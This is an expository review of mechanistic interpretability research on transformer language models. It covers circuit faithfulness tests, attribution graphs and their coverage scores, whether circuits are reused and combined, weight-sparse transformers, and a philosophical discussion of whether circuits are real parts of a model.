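Two circuits that researchers built into tiny transformers passed the tests. Researchers discovered the other four in trained models. The induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and the circuit for Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The IOI circuit and the circuit for choosing a later year, both from GPT-2 Small, passed none. The induction and documentation circuits came from much smaller transformers.

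Failing the equivalence test can mean very little, because the test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scored 0.001 logits below the model on every prompt would fail, and one that was alternately 3 logits too high and 3 too low would pass. Failing the independence test is more informative, because it means that components outside the circuit still carry information about the task, as one would expect if the circuit left out some backup components.

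Passing is also weak evidence, since it only means the test found no violation. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss violations.

They also compared the circuits with random ones, which is an easier test. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, yet about a fifth of its edges could be removed without much loss, as could about half the edges in the circuit for years. So these circuits are far from arbitrary, but they are not exact.

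Later work has repeated the comparison with random circuits. All 75 copying circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* outperformed 100 random edge sets of the same size. This is a weak test, because an algorithm had optimised the circuits but not the random sets. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses a fairer control, which shuffles the labels within pairs of prompts and repeats the whole selection procedure. A circuit that passes this control is unlikely to come from the search alone, though it could still be one of several alternative circuits.

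### Prompts on which circuits fail

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which a circuit differs most from its model. They combined 1,000 ordinary prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two outputs for all million pairs.

For the IOI circuit, the divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64 on the worst prompt, "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model strongly predicted "Tiffany", while the circuit's top three predictions were "them", "the" and "Daniel", a name from the corrupted prompt. A divergence this large means the circuit gave "Tiffany" a probability of less than one in a million.

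Much of the average came from pairing prompts that had different places and objects. The original tests kept the place and object the same in the corrupted sentence, whereas here a sentence about a basketball in a house could be paired with one about a drink in a garden. With matched pairs, the average fell to 0.59. The worst case was still nearly 9, so the extreme failures don't depend on mismatched sentences.

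Of the ten IOI pairs on which the circuit does worst, six involve a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. But the other four involve a basketball. In all ten, the right answer is a woman's name and every name in the corrupted sentence is a man's. Components that track gender might explain the failures at least as well, but nobody seems to have tested this.

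The circuit for Python documentation failed in a similar way. The circuit that handles years did much better, and its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

By one calculation, about 1,050 randomly sampled prompts are enough to put a reliable upper limit on the 99th percentile of the divergence between the circuit and the full model, but no number of prompts can do the same for the maximum. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* instead proves that a circuit stays faithful over a continuous range of inputs and replacement values.

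A circuit can also fail by answering correctly on prompts the model gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues collected prompts on which GPT-2 Small picks the wrong name. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit agreed with the model on more than 99% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The model makes so few errors on this task that they hardly affect an average over all prompts.

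Many errors are near-ties, so small disturbances can flip them. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that the model had preferred by equally small margins. That comparison removed much of the gap on some other tasks, but a gap remained in every IOI test.

### Attribution graphs

Graphs of features, which explain a model's behaviour on a single prompt, need different measures of coverage. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version, the attribution graph.

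The first step is to build a *replacement model*, in which a trained cross-layer transcoder takes the place of the MLPs. Each of the transcoder's features reads one direction from the residual stream and becomes active only above a threshold. An active feature can add to the output of the MLP in its own layer and every later one. The transcoder is trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs with few active features. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

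The replacement model is only a rough copy of the original. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The test was fairly hard because Ameisen and colleagues left out tokens that the model predicted with more than 80% confidence. On a much narrower set of prompts, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

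To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the copy. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. They then add an *error node* at each layer and token position, which supplies the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. The corrected copy gives the same output as the original, but only because the error nodes contain everything the features missed, and the graph doesn't explain where the error nodes' values come from.

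With attention and normalisation fixed, the features affect each other linearly. An edge's weight is the source feature's activation times a constant, and a feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges. The full graph can have millions of edges, so the last step is *pruning*, which keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output, counted along all paths. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and lowers completeness, one of the graph's two coverage measures, by about 20%. For one prompt, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27.

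### What the coverage scores measure

The *completeness score* is the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence. The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt without passing through an error node.

Suppose the prompt activates feature A, A activates B, and B raises the output's logit. At each of these three steps, 20% of the input comes from error nodes. Completeness is then 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51. Longer chains lower the replacement score even if each step is equally well explained.

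On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 for separate transcoders at each layer. The replacement scores differ much more, at 0.61 and 0.37. The cross-layer transcoder scores higher partly because one of its features can replace a whole chain of similar features, which shortens the paths. But if the original model computes the result in several steps, the shorter graph describes a computation that the model doesn't perform, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge.

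Newer figures are mostly higher. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training these transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of 0.95 on GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness of 0.902 over 100 prompts, against 0.577 and 0.894 with a simpler way of choosing active features. The studies differ in models, prompts and number of active features, so they don't establish a trend.

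A feature counts as explained in these scores even if no one understands it. When *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* counted only the features it had grouped and labelled, the replacement score averaged 0.53 and the completeness score averaged 0.83 across two prompts about capital cities.

The scores also don't measure whether the graph explains the model's attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. Fixing the attention patterns removes that step from the graph without creating an error node, so neither score falls.

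Perhaps the most useful estimate is therefore informal. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and found that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Why explanations fall short

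One possible reason is that the circuit leaves out parts the model uses, including redundant ones. If so, restoring a limited number of specific components should improve the score on new prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested this on errors that the model makes but the IOI circuit doesn't reproduce. They added 63 pairs of a head and a token position to the circuit, and on new sentences the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points, and random additions of the same size did worse. In one case, the restored heads changed where the name movers attended, and the circuit then gave the model's wrong answer, "Courtney", instead of "Sara".

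This is good evidence of omission, but not necessarily of redundancy, because on these prompts the missing heads changed the answer. Showing redundancy would require removing heads together and finding the OR pattern.

Adding parts to a circuit does not always make it more faithful, however. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that, on one prompt, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267 (lower is better), while larger circuits from the same search had scores as high as about 80. A circuit can get worse when it gains one side of a cancelling pair without the other.

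A second possibility is that the circuit's units are badly chosen. Researchers can test this by changing the units while keeping the model, prompts and metric the same. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared transcoder features with the model's own neurons. In the later layers, more than half of feature activations came from features that nearly duplicated a single neuron. The other features varied more between training runs and matched the MLP's local behaviour poorly.

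They also built a replacement model from each layer's most active neurons and a small trained correction. Its predictions were closer to the original model's than the transcoders' were, although it reproduced the MLPs' outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to have little effect on behaviour. But one family of transcoders had higher replacement scores, and transcoders were much better at representing specific two-word phrases.

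The third possibility is that the behaviour has no compact mechanism. The necessary circuit should then stay large whatever units one chooses, even after a thorough search for redundant parts. *Failure by Interference* (2025) gives a suggestive example from models closing brackets in code. With all MLPs kept, GPT-2 Small needed one head at one token position to reach a faithfulness of at least 0.9 when closing one or two brackets, but 1,264 such heads when closing three. CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on code, needed only five for three brackets, so the task itself does not require a large circuit.

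Even this example is not conclusive, because the study added heads in order of their individual effects, which can be misleading when heads compensate for each other. A better search might find a much smaller circuit. More generally, one can only reach this third explanation by elimination, since a compact mechanism may exist in units nobody has tried.

Addition seems to be a case in between. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path in Claude 3.5 Haiku that estimates the sum as roughly 92 and another that computes its last digit, 5. Together they give 95. Each path is simple enough to understand, but the model has no single procedure for adding.

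### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Defenders of circuit research reply that an incomplete explanation can still be useful if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the model. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their attribution graph contained features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". When they suppressed these features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

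This is strong evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, and error nodes elsewhere in the graph do not undermine it. But this step is only part of the explanation, because the same graph also has a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses Texas.

Wang and colleagues also used the IOI circuit to make a successful prediction. The circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so repeating both names should lead the model to make more mistakes. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John's name instead. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

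Attribution graphs are less reliable at predicting details. Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature. The corrected copy predicts the effect of a disturbance fairly well one layer later, but the errors grow with each further layer. In the addition example, suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model were adding 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give an answer ending in 2, but the model answered 91.

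The reply is stronger when someone wants to know whether a particular step exists than when they want to rule something out. Lindsey and colleagues think their method would quite likely miss a computation that matters for safety, so finding nothing dangerous in a graph should reassure people only slightly.

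## Whether circuits can be separated, reused and combined

If circuits were modular, researchers could explain a new task with parts they already understood from old ones. This requires that a circuit keep its function when another task uses it, and that the combined effect of two circuits be predictable from what each does alone. There is some good evidence that circuits keep their function across tasks, but much less that they combine predictably. The clearest examples of separate circuits come from models that researchers trained to have them.

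### Two tasks that share most of their heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the IOI task with Colored Objects, in which prompts list three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Small does badly on Colored Objects, so they used GPT-2 Medium, after confirming that its IOI circuit is much the same as GPT-2 Small's.

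The IOI and Colored Objects tasks both require the model to choose which of several words in the prompt to copy, and both circuits start by detecting a repeated word and end with mover heads. In between, the IOI circuit uses inhibition heads to steer the movers away from the wrong name, while the Colored Objects circuit uses "content gatherer" heads to pass the movers information about which object the question refers to. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, roughly the result of picking one of the three colours at random.

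Of the 32 heads that appear in either circuit, 25 (78%) appear in both. Of the other seven, three inhibition heads and a negative mover head appear only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherers appear only in the other circuit. Circuits don't always overlap this much, since in GPT-2 Small the IOI circuit shares essentially no heads with the circuit for choosing a later year.

A second experiment is better evidence of reuse than the list of heads. The inhibition heads are active on Colored Objects but act on all the colours instead of just the wrong ones, which slightly hurts performance. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads so that this part of the circuit behaved as it does in IOI. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and later heads changed as expected from the IOI circuit. The inhibition heads therefore seem to affect the movers in the same way on both tasks, which would meet the first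 requirement. But the researchers had to create this reuse, since GPT-2 Medium gets no benefit from these heads on Colored Objects without the adjustment.

### Reusable modules or parts that every task needs

The circuits for two tasks can share a component for two different reasons. The component may do a particular job that both tasks need, such as detecting a repeated word. Or nearly everything the model does may depend on it, as with an early MLP that puts tokens into a form later layers can use.

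One can test whether a shared component has a specific function or is general-purpose by removing it and giving the model a task that shouldn't need that function. For example, if the component only detects repeated words, the model should still be able to add numbers without it. If it can't, the component is probably general-purpose.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applies this kind of test to five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, IOI and science questions. For each prompt, the researchers kept the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of its prompts. They built circuits once from whole heads and MLPs and once from single MLP neurons, using two scoring methods, EAP-IG (a refinement of edge attribution patching) and relevance patching.

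In the table, consistency is the median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is missing, minus its average loss when another task's circuit is missing.

| Units | Scoring method | Consistency | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLPs | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 |
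| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLPs hardly vary between prompts, but removing one damages other tasks almost as much as its own task. Circuits made of neurons are specific to their task, although most of the neurons that matter differ from prompt to prompt. In a smaller test on one Gemma model, circuits made of features behaved much like circuits made of neurons.

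Saturation could partly explain why the gap for heads and MLPs is small. If removing any of the circuits ruins the model, removing a task's own circuit can't do much more damage than removing another's. The researchers also tried removing only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. For the addition circuit, this reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks, so the circuit contains something specific to addition that wasn't visible in the first comparison. For the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components damaged other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, or more.

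In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, which look like general-purpose parts. Fourteen of them were MLPs, although MLPs are only about 4% of the model's components. The other three were attention heads. One attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to whatever tokens mattered for the task.

This doesn't settle what the 25 heads shared by IOI and Colored Objects do, because Merullo and colleagues left MLPs out of their search. They also did not test whether unrelated tasks need the same heads, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out. Their repair experiment still favours a reusable module, at least for the inhibition and mover heads, because heads that merely keep the model running would probably not have such specific and predictable effects.

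The amount of sharing also depends on the scoring method. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) reports circuits that look much more specific to their tasks. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding, where the model has to recall which object is in which box. The entity-binding circuit had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition.

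The two results are compatible because Rai and colleagues kept only the circuit, while the other study removed it. A circuit can be unable to perform another task on its own but still be necessary for it. Suppose every task needs some general parts G, addition also needs a, and entity binding also needs b. The addition circuit is then {G, a}, and the entity binding circuit is {G, b}. Keeping only the addition circuit makes entity binding fail because b is missing, and removing the addition circuit makes it fail because G is missing.

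### Moving a circuit within one task

A circuit may not transfer even between versions of the same task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and compared 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit did. In 86 pairs, this held in only one direction, and in seven it held in neither. In a Qwen model, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task and 0.27 on recalling the eighth. The 86 one-way cases aren't clear failures of reuse, because the model may handle a harder variant with the easier variant's circuit plus extra components.

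Addition allows a stricter test, because a model could add long numbers by reusing one circuit for single digits. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) measured how much each of some 79,000 edges in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model mattered for 64 kinds of addition problem, defined by the number of digits in each operand. The kinds of problem fell into about five groups, based on how the edges ranked in importance for each. Adding a one-digit number to an eight-digit number fell into a different group from adding a two-digit number to an eight-digit number. In some cases, putting the longer number second instead of first changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

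Sun concludes that the model doesn't systematically reuse its circuits for smaller problems. However, the number of groups depends on how high the rank correlation between two kinds of problem must be to group them together. A threshold of 0.6 gives five groups, while 0.4 gives only one. The model may use many of the same edges across all the problems but rely on them to different degrees.

### Joining circuits

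The simplest way to combine two circuits is to keep every part that belongs to either one. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried this in a 58-million-parameter transformer they had trained on ten string-editing operations. For each operation, they found a circuit of individual activations and replaced all activations outside it with average values.

One circuit performs "repeat", which writes a sequence twice, and another performs "reverse", which writes it backwards. Neither circuit could perform "echo", which writes the sequence and then its last item again, but the two combined did so 78% of the time. Mondorf and colleagues take such results as a sign of some modularity.

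The joined circuit's ability to echo is impressive, but it isn't what one would expect from composing repeat and reverse. Given A B C, repeat produces A B C A B C and reverse produces C B A. Performing one and then the other would give C B A C B A, whereas echo gives A B C C. The whole model can already echo with over 95% accuracy, so the reverse circuit may just have restored parts of the echo mechanism that the repeat circuit lacked. Joining the repeat circuit to a random set of activations as large as the reverse circuit would help rule this out.

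Joining circuits also made them worse at tasks they could already do. On its own, the reverse circuit reverses correctly 96% of the time, but only 45% when joined with the circuit for "swap", which exchanges the first and last items. The result depends on which circuit comes first, because the parts outside both circuits take their average values from the first circuit's task.

Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) report in *CircuitTree* that Yu and colleagues (2025) joined two GPT-2 circuits for different tasks and largely preserved both functions. Wei and colleagues had less success with HuBERT, a speech model. They found 39 circuits that each detect one vowel or consonant, but pairs of vowel circuits performed substantially worse when joined in a plain union than when run separately. They give two reasons: a circuit with many more weights can dominate a smaller one, and a weight that helps one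 circuit can harm the other.

They therefore rescaled the circuits and went through the model's weight matrices one at a time, merging the circuits' versions of a matrix only if every circuit still worked nearly as well afterward. The final system transcribed syllables with 64.8% accuracy, compared with 66.0% for the unmerged circuits. In the final system, 99.5% of the matrices were shared by at least some of the circuits, but only 30.3% were shared by all of them.

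Circuits can therefore share a lot if someone checks each merge and keeps apart whatever conflicts, but modules that combined freely would not need this checking. The syllables are also weak evidence that circuits can jointly produce a new ability, because another circuit decides whether the vowel or the consonant comes first and a fixed template then orders the two sounds.

Searching for a joint circuit from the start seems to work better than joining two finished ones. Rai and colleagues ran a search on an equal mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.92 and 0.60 for separate circuits of the same size. Of the joint circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% in only the addition circuit and 55% in only the entity-binding circuit. This suggests that two mechanisms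 can fit into one small subgraph without interfering with each other. However, each prompt needed only one of the mechanisms, and a prompt that needed both at once would be a harder test.

### Training a transformer to have small circuits

Ordinary training does little to keep a model's circuits separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed the training to encourage separation. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. This left each neuron with only a few connections.

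The models were trained to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest set of nodes that reached a target loss when every other node was fixed at its average value. A node is a single neuron, a single channel within an attention head, or a single read from or write to the residual stream, so nodes are much smaller than attention heads. An edge is one nonzero weight. The circuit therefore consists entirely of the model's own parts, unlike an attribution graph.

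On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without the constraint on its weights) that predicted code equally well. These circuits were sufficient to do the tasks. They were also necessary, because removing them from the otherwise intact model severely damaged its performance.

One circuit closes strings. A Python string that opens with a single quote has to end with one, and the same goes for double quotes. The circuit does this with 12 nodes and 9 edges:

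1. At the opening quote, two neurons in the first MLP become active. One is positive for either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to decide where to attend, so the end of the string attends back to the opening quote.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it raises the logit of the matching quote.

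The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the model, including the nine in the circuit. They therefore have few connections through which they could do anything else.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole context, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Since a longer list dilutes the average, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. This happened in the full sparse model and in dense models of similar ability.

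The bracket circuit also contains redundancy, even though the model learned it under a severe limit on the number of weights. A later attention layer writes nearly the same signal to the same channel as an earlier one. Gao and colleagues removed the later copy and scaled up the earlier one to compensate.

### Bridges to dense models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. At a fixed overall size, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect such models to ever match the most capable ones.

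They therefore tried to use sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations before every attention layer and MLP. The training rewarded accurate translation and required runs that begin in one model and finish in the other to match the dense model's predictions.

In one test, researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote from double to single and used a bridge to translate the change for the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The first result is good evidence that the dense model represents the type of quote in a direction the bridge can find, but it does not show that the dense model computes the answer with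 the same few connections as the sparse model.

### Circuits for a task the model doesn't do

The work on alternative IOI circuits did not include a control that ran the same search for a behaviour the model doesn't have. Drori (2026) ran this control in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, using weight-sparse models trained on simple stories.

Drori mostly replicated the smaller circuits. In one task, the model reads a clause about a named person and continues with "he" or "she". Pruning found a circuit of about 10 nodes for this. Drori then changed the right answers to "is" for men's names and "when" for women's, which makes no sense as English. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The larger size is a little reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few for something the model doesn't do.

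The pruned circuits also differed from the original models in how they worked. One node responded to women's names in the pruned model and to men's names in the original. In another experiment, Drori pruned a model on a simplified IOI task in which the two people always had different genders. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both people had the same gender, although the full model gave it 81%. This would happen if these circuits predicted whichever pronoun didn't fit the second name.

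Drori used zero ablation instead of the mean ablation used by Gao and colleagues. This gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Drori's results are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training. They also don't discredit the bracket circuit, because a failure predicted from it occurred in the unpruned model.

### Individual weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set a single weight to zero and record where in ordinary text the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes short rules, based on these places, for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". The method doesn't use pruning or start from a task.

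To test a rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies and measure how much of the lost performance returns. They call this the recovery. They then restore it only where the rule doesn't apply, which gives the inverse. The score is

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose zeroing a weight raises the model's loss by 10 units. If restoring the weight only on tokens where the rule applies leaves an increase of 2, the recovery is 0.8. If restoring it only on the other tokens leaves an increase of 9, the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, so it is min(0.8, 0.9) = 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75. Rules that apply to more than half of all tokens don't count.

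In the strictest version of the test, a rule must hold reliably across ten samples of new text. The table gives the share of nonzero MLP weights that passed.

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia 70M | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Only about 0.2% of the sparse model's weights, including those that are zero, have a reliable rule, which is a smaller share than in the dense model. Sparse training helps mainly by leaving only about 2% of the weights unexplained, compared with more than 98% in the dense model.

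Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also examined a neuron in the sparse code model that responds to numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and the rules for these weights include separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. A rule describes when a weight matters but not what it computes. The rules also cover only a few neighbouring tokens, so the method would miss a weight that depends on, for example, being inside an open string.

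### Is the clarity due to the constraint?

Weight-sparse models show that a transformer can do at least some tasks with small circuits that people can follow from beginning to end. It is much less clear that dense models contain similar circuits in a more tangled form. Sparsity prevents a model from spreading a function widely, because a neuron with a handful of connections can't take part in hundreds of computations. Dense models can spread functions widely, and their larger circuits and mostly inexplicable weights suggest that they do.

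Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of model work alike. The same tokens are hard for both to predict, about as consistently as for two dense models that differ only in their random starting weights. However, different mechanisms could produce this similarity in behaviour. The failure on long nested lists is more specific evidence, and suggests that dense models also estimate depth using something like an average.

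There is also little evidence so far on whether circuits in these models can be combined, because Gao and colleagues tested each circuit on its own task. Their circuits are so small that it would be fairly easy to keep two of them, such as those for quotes and brackets, ablate everything else, and test whether the model can still do both tasks.

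## Whether circuits are real units or a convenient idealization

Researchers can train a sparse model whose circuits people can follow from beginning to end. Ordinary models are messier. Backup heads take over from the heads that normally write the answer, different searches return different edges, and neighbouring layers partly cancel each other. One possible conclusion is that circuits are not really parts of these models. The argument for it goes like this:

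1. A real part of a system has a causal role of its own.
2. A component has no causal role of its own if its role shifts when others are missing, overlaps with theirs, or multiplies across several sets of components that produce the same behaviour.
3. Ablations and circuit searches show that the roles of a language model's components do shift, overlap and multiply.
4. A circuit is a real part of a model only if its components are.

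Therefore, circuits are not real parts.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who wants to keep circuits has to reject a premise. The second and fourth are the weakest.

### How independent does a part have to be?

The first premise, read strictly, rules out most things people call parts. If a person loses a kidney, the other grows and filters more blood, but nobody concludes that kidneys aren't parts of the body. A useful version of the premise must allow parts to depend on each other to some degree.

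Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, proposed a standard for whether a system's parts are real units. A system is *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its subsystems are weak, but not negligible, compared with the interactions inside them. His example is a building with perfect insulation around the outside, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. In a table of the heat flow rates between every pair of cubicles, with cubicles from the same room grouped together, the large numbers fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and everything outside the blocks is below a small number ε.

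Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each, and heat is exchanged at a rate of 1 per hour between cubicles in the same room and 0.01 per hour between facing cubicles in different rooms. Temperature differences within a room halve about every 20 minutes, while the difference between the two rooms takes about 35 hours to halve. In the short run, each room behaves almost as if the other didn't exist. In the long run, it depends on the other room only through that room's average temperature, so tracking one temperature per room is enough.

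Each layer of a transformer runs only once per forward pass, so a transformer has no long run in this sense, but the idea still applies. A group of components is a part if changes elsewhere hardly affect it, or affect it only through some overall quantity. The final normalisation meets the second condition, because each component's share of a logit depends on all the others only through the single number S. By Simon's standard, then, the self-repair that comes from rescaling is not evidence against parts being real.

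What counts as a part also depends on ε, the strength below which we ignore interactions. Simon notes that in chemistry, setting ε just below the strength of a covalent bond divides matter into molecules. We can apply a similar threshold to the slopes that Ahmad and colleagues measured when they varied the signal of two name movers in GPT-2 Small. Head 10.7 had a slope of −0.886 logits, and the next steepest was −0.127. If ε is 0.2, head 10.7 forms one part with the two name movers, and the other nine later heads lie outside it. Lowering ε to 0.015 expands the part to include eight of the ten later heads.

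McGrath and colleagues described their model's layers as loosely coupled because ablating one usually affected only a few later ones. This only slightly favours near-decomposability, because some of those interactions were strong. Later layers restored about 70% of what middle layers had contributed, and Simon's criterion would put two strongly coupled layers in the same part.

Wang and colleagues did something similar when they added the backup heads to their circuit. But it is hard to know when to stop adding heads. Even with the backup heads included, removing some sets of heads left the circuit behaving very differently from the model, so the 26-head circuit evidently leaves out some strong interactions.

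Some components may interact strongly with nearly all the others. Simon met this problem in economics, where most industries have strong links to only a few others, but consumers have links to almost every industry. He kept the idea of near-decomposability and treated consumption as a special case. One could treat the 17 components shared by all six task circuits in a Llama model the same way.

It is also unclear whether to expect near-decomposability in a trained network. Simon argued that complex systems evolve much faster if they can build on stable intermediate forms. He compared this to opening a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Finding the combination blindly takes about fifty billion billion tries on average, but only about 500 if each dial clicks at its correct setting. Gradient descent also gets a signal for each weight, but that signal depends on the current values of all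 the other weights, so training doesn't have to finish one part before starting another. This may be why Gao and colleagues had to add a constraint to get cleanly separated circuits.

### What it means for a role to shift

The third premise is mostly true, but a component's "role" can mean either the function it computes or what it contributes on a given input. Ablation leaves the model's weights unchanged, so each remaining component computes the same function as before, but its input changes, and therefore so does its contribution. Similarly, a heater with a thermostat has the same role every day in the first sense, though it contributes a lot of heat on a cold day and none on a warm one.

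Copy suppression is a role in this sense, because we can state the rule that describes head 10.7 without referring to any other component. The head applies the same rule to its input whatever the name movers do, although they affect how much it subtracts. The second premise is therefore false if a shift in role just means a shift in contribution.

The backup heads are a harder case. Nobody has found the signal that most of them respond to, so the rule they follow is still unknown.

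Overlap between circuits is less damaging to the claim that they are real. Two behaviours can share a component because both need the one thing it does, as the IOI and Colored Objects tasks both need heads that move a word to the output. This counts against the idea that each component serves a single task, but a component can serve several tasks and still be real.

The evidence that a single task can have several circuits is the weakest. Removing either of the two IOI subgraphs that Chen, Jin and colleagues found made the model fail, and Drori's pruning found small circuits even for tasks that the model doesn't do. Some of the variety may therefore come from the search rather than the model.

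### Decomposition can survive when localisation fails

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers of science William Bechtel and Robert Richardson describe two strategies for discovering mechanisms. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies them to neural networks. *Decomposition* divides a system's behaviour into simpler operations, or the system itself into physical parts. *Localisation* assigns each operation to a part. Anyone who localises an operation must show that something in the system really performs it.

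Bechtel and Richardson treat both strategies as rules of thumb that can fail. They work best when one can study each part's role separately. In a highly integrated system, what a part does depends so much on the rest that assigning it one operation is a mistake.

In their analysis of the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues divided the task into detecting the repeated name, steering attention away from it and copying the other name, and they assigned each operation to a class of heads. Self-repair undermines the claim that three particular heads do the copying. It does much less to undermine the division of the task, because something still has to copy "Mary" after those heads are removed.

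The Pythia head that stopped moving names partway through training also counts mainly against localisation, since the model's overall procedure stayed the same.

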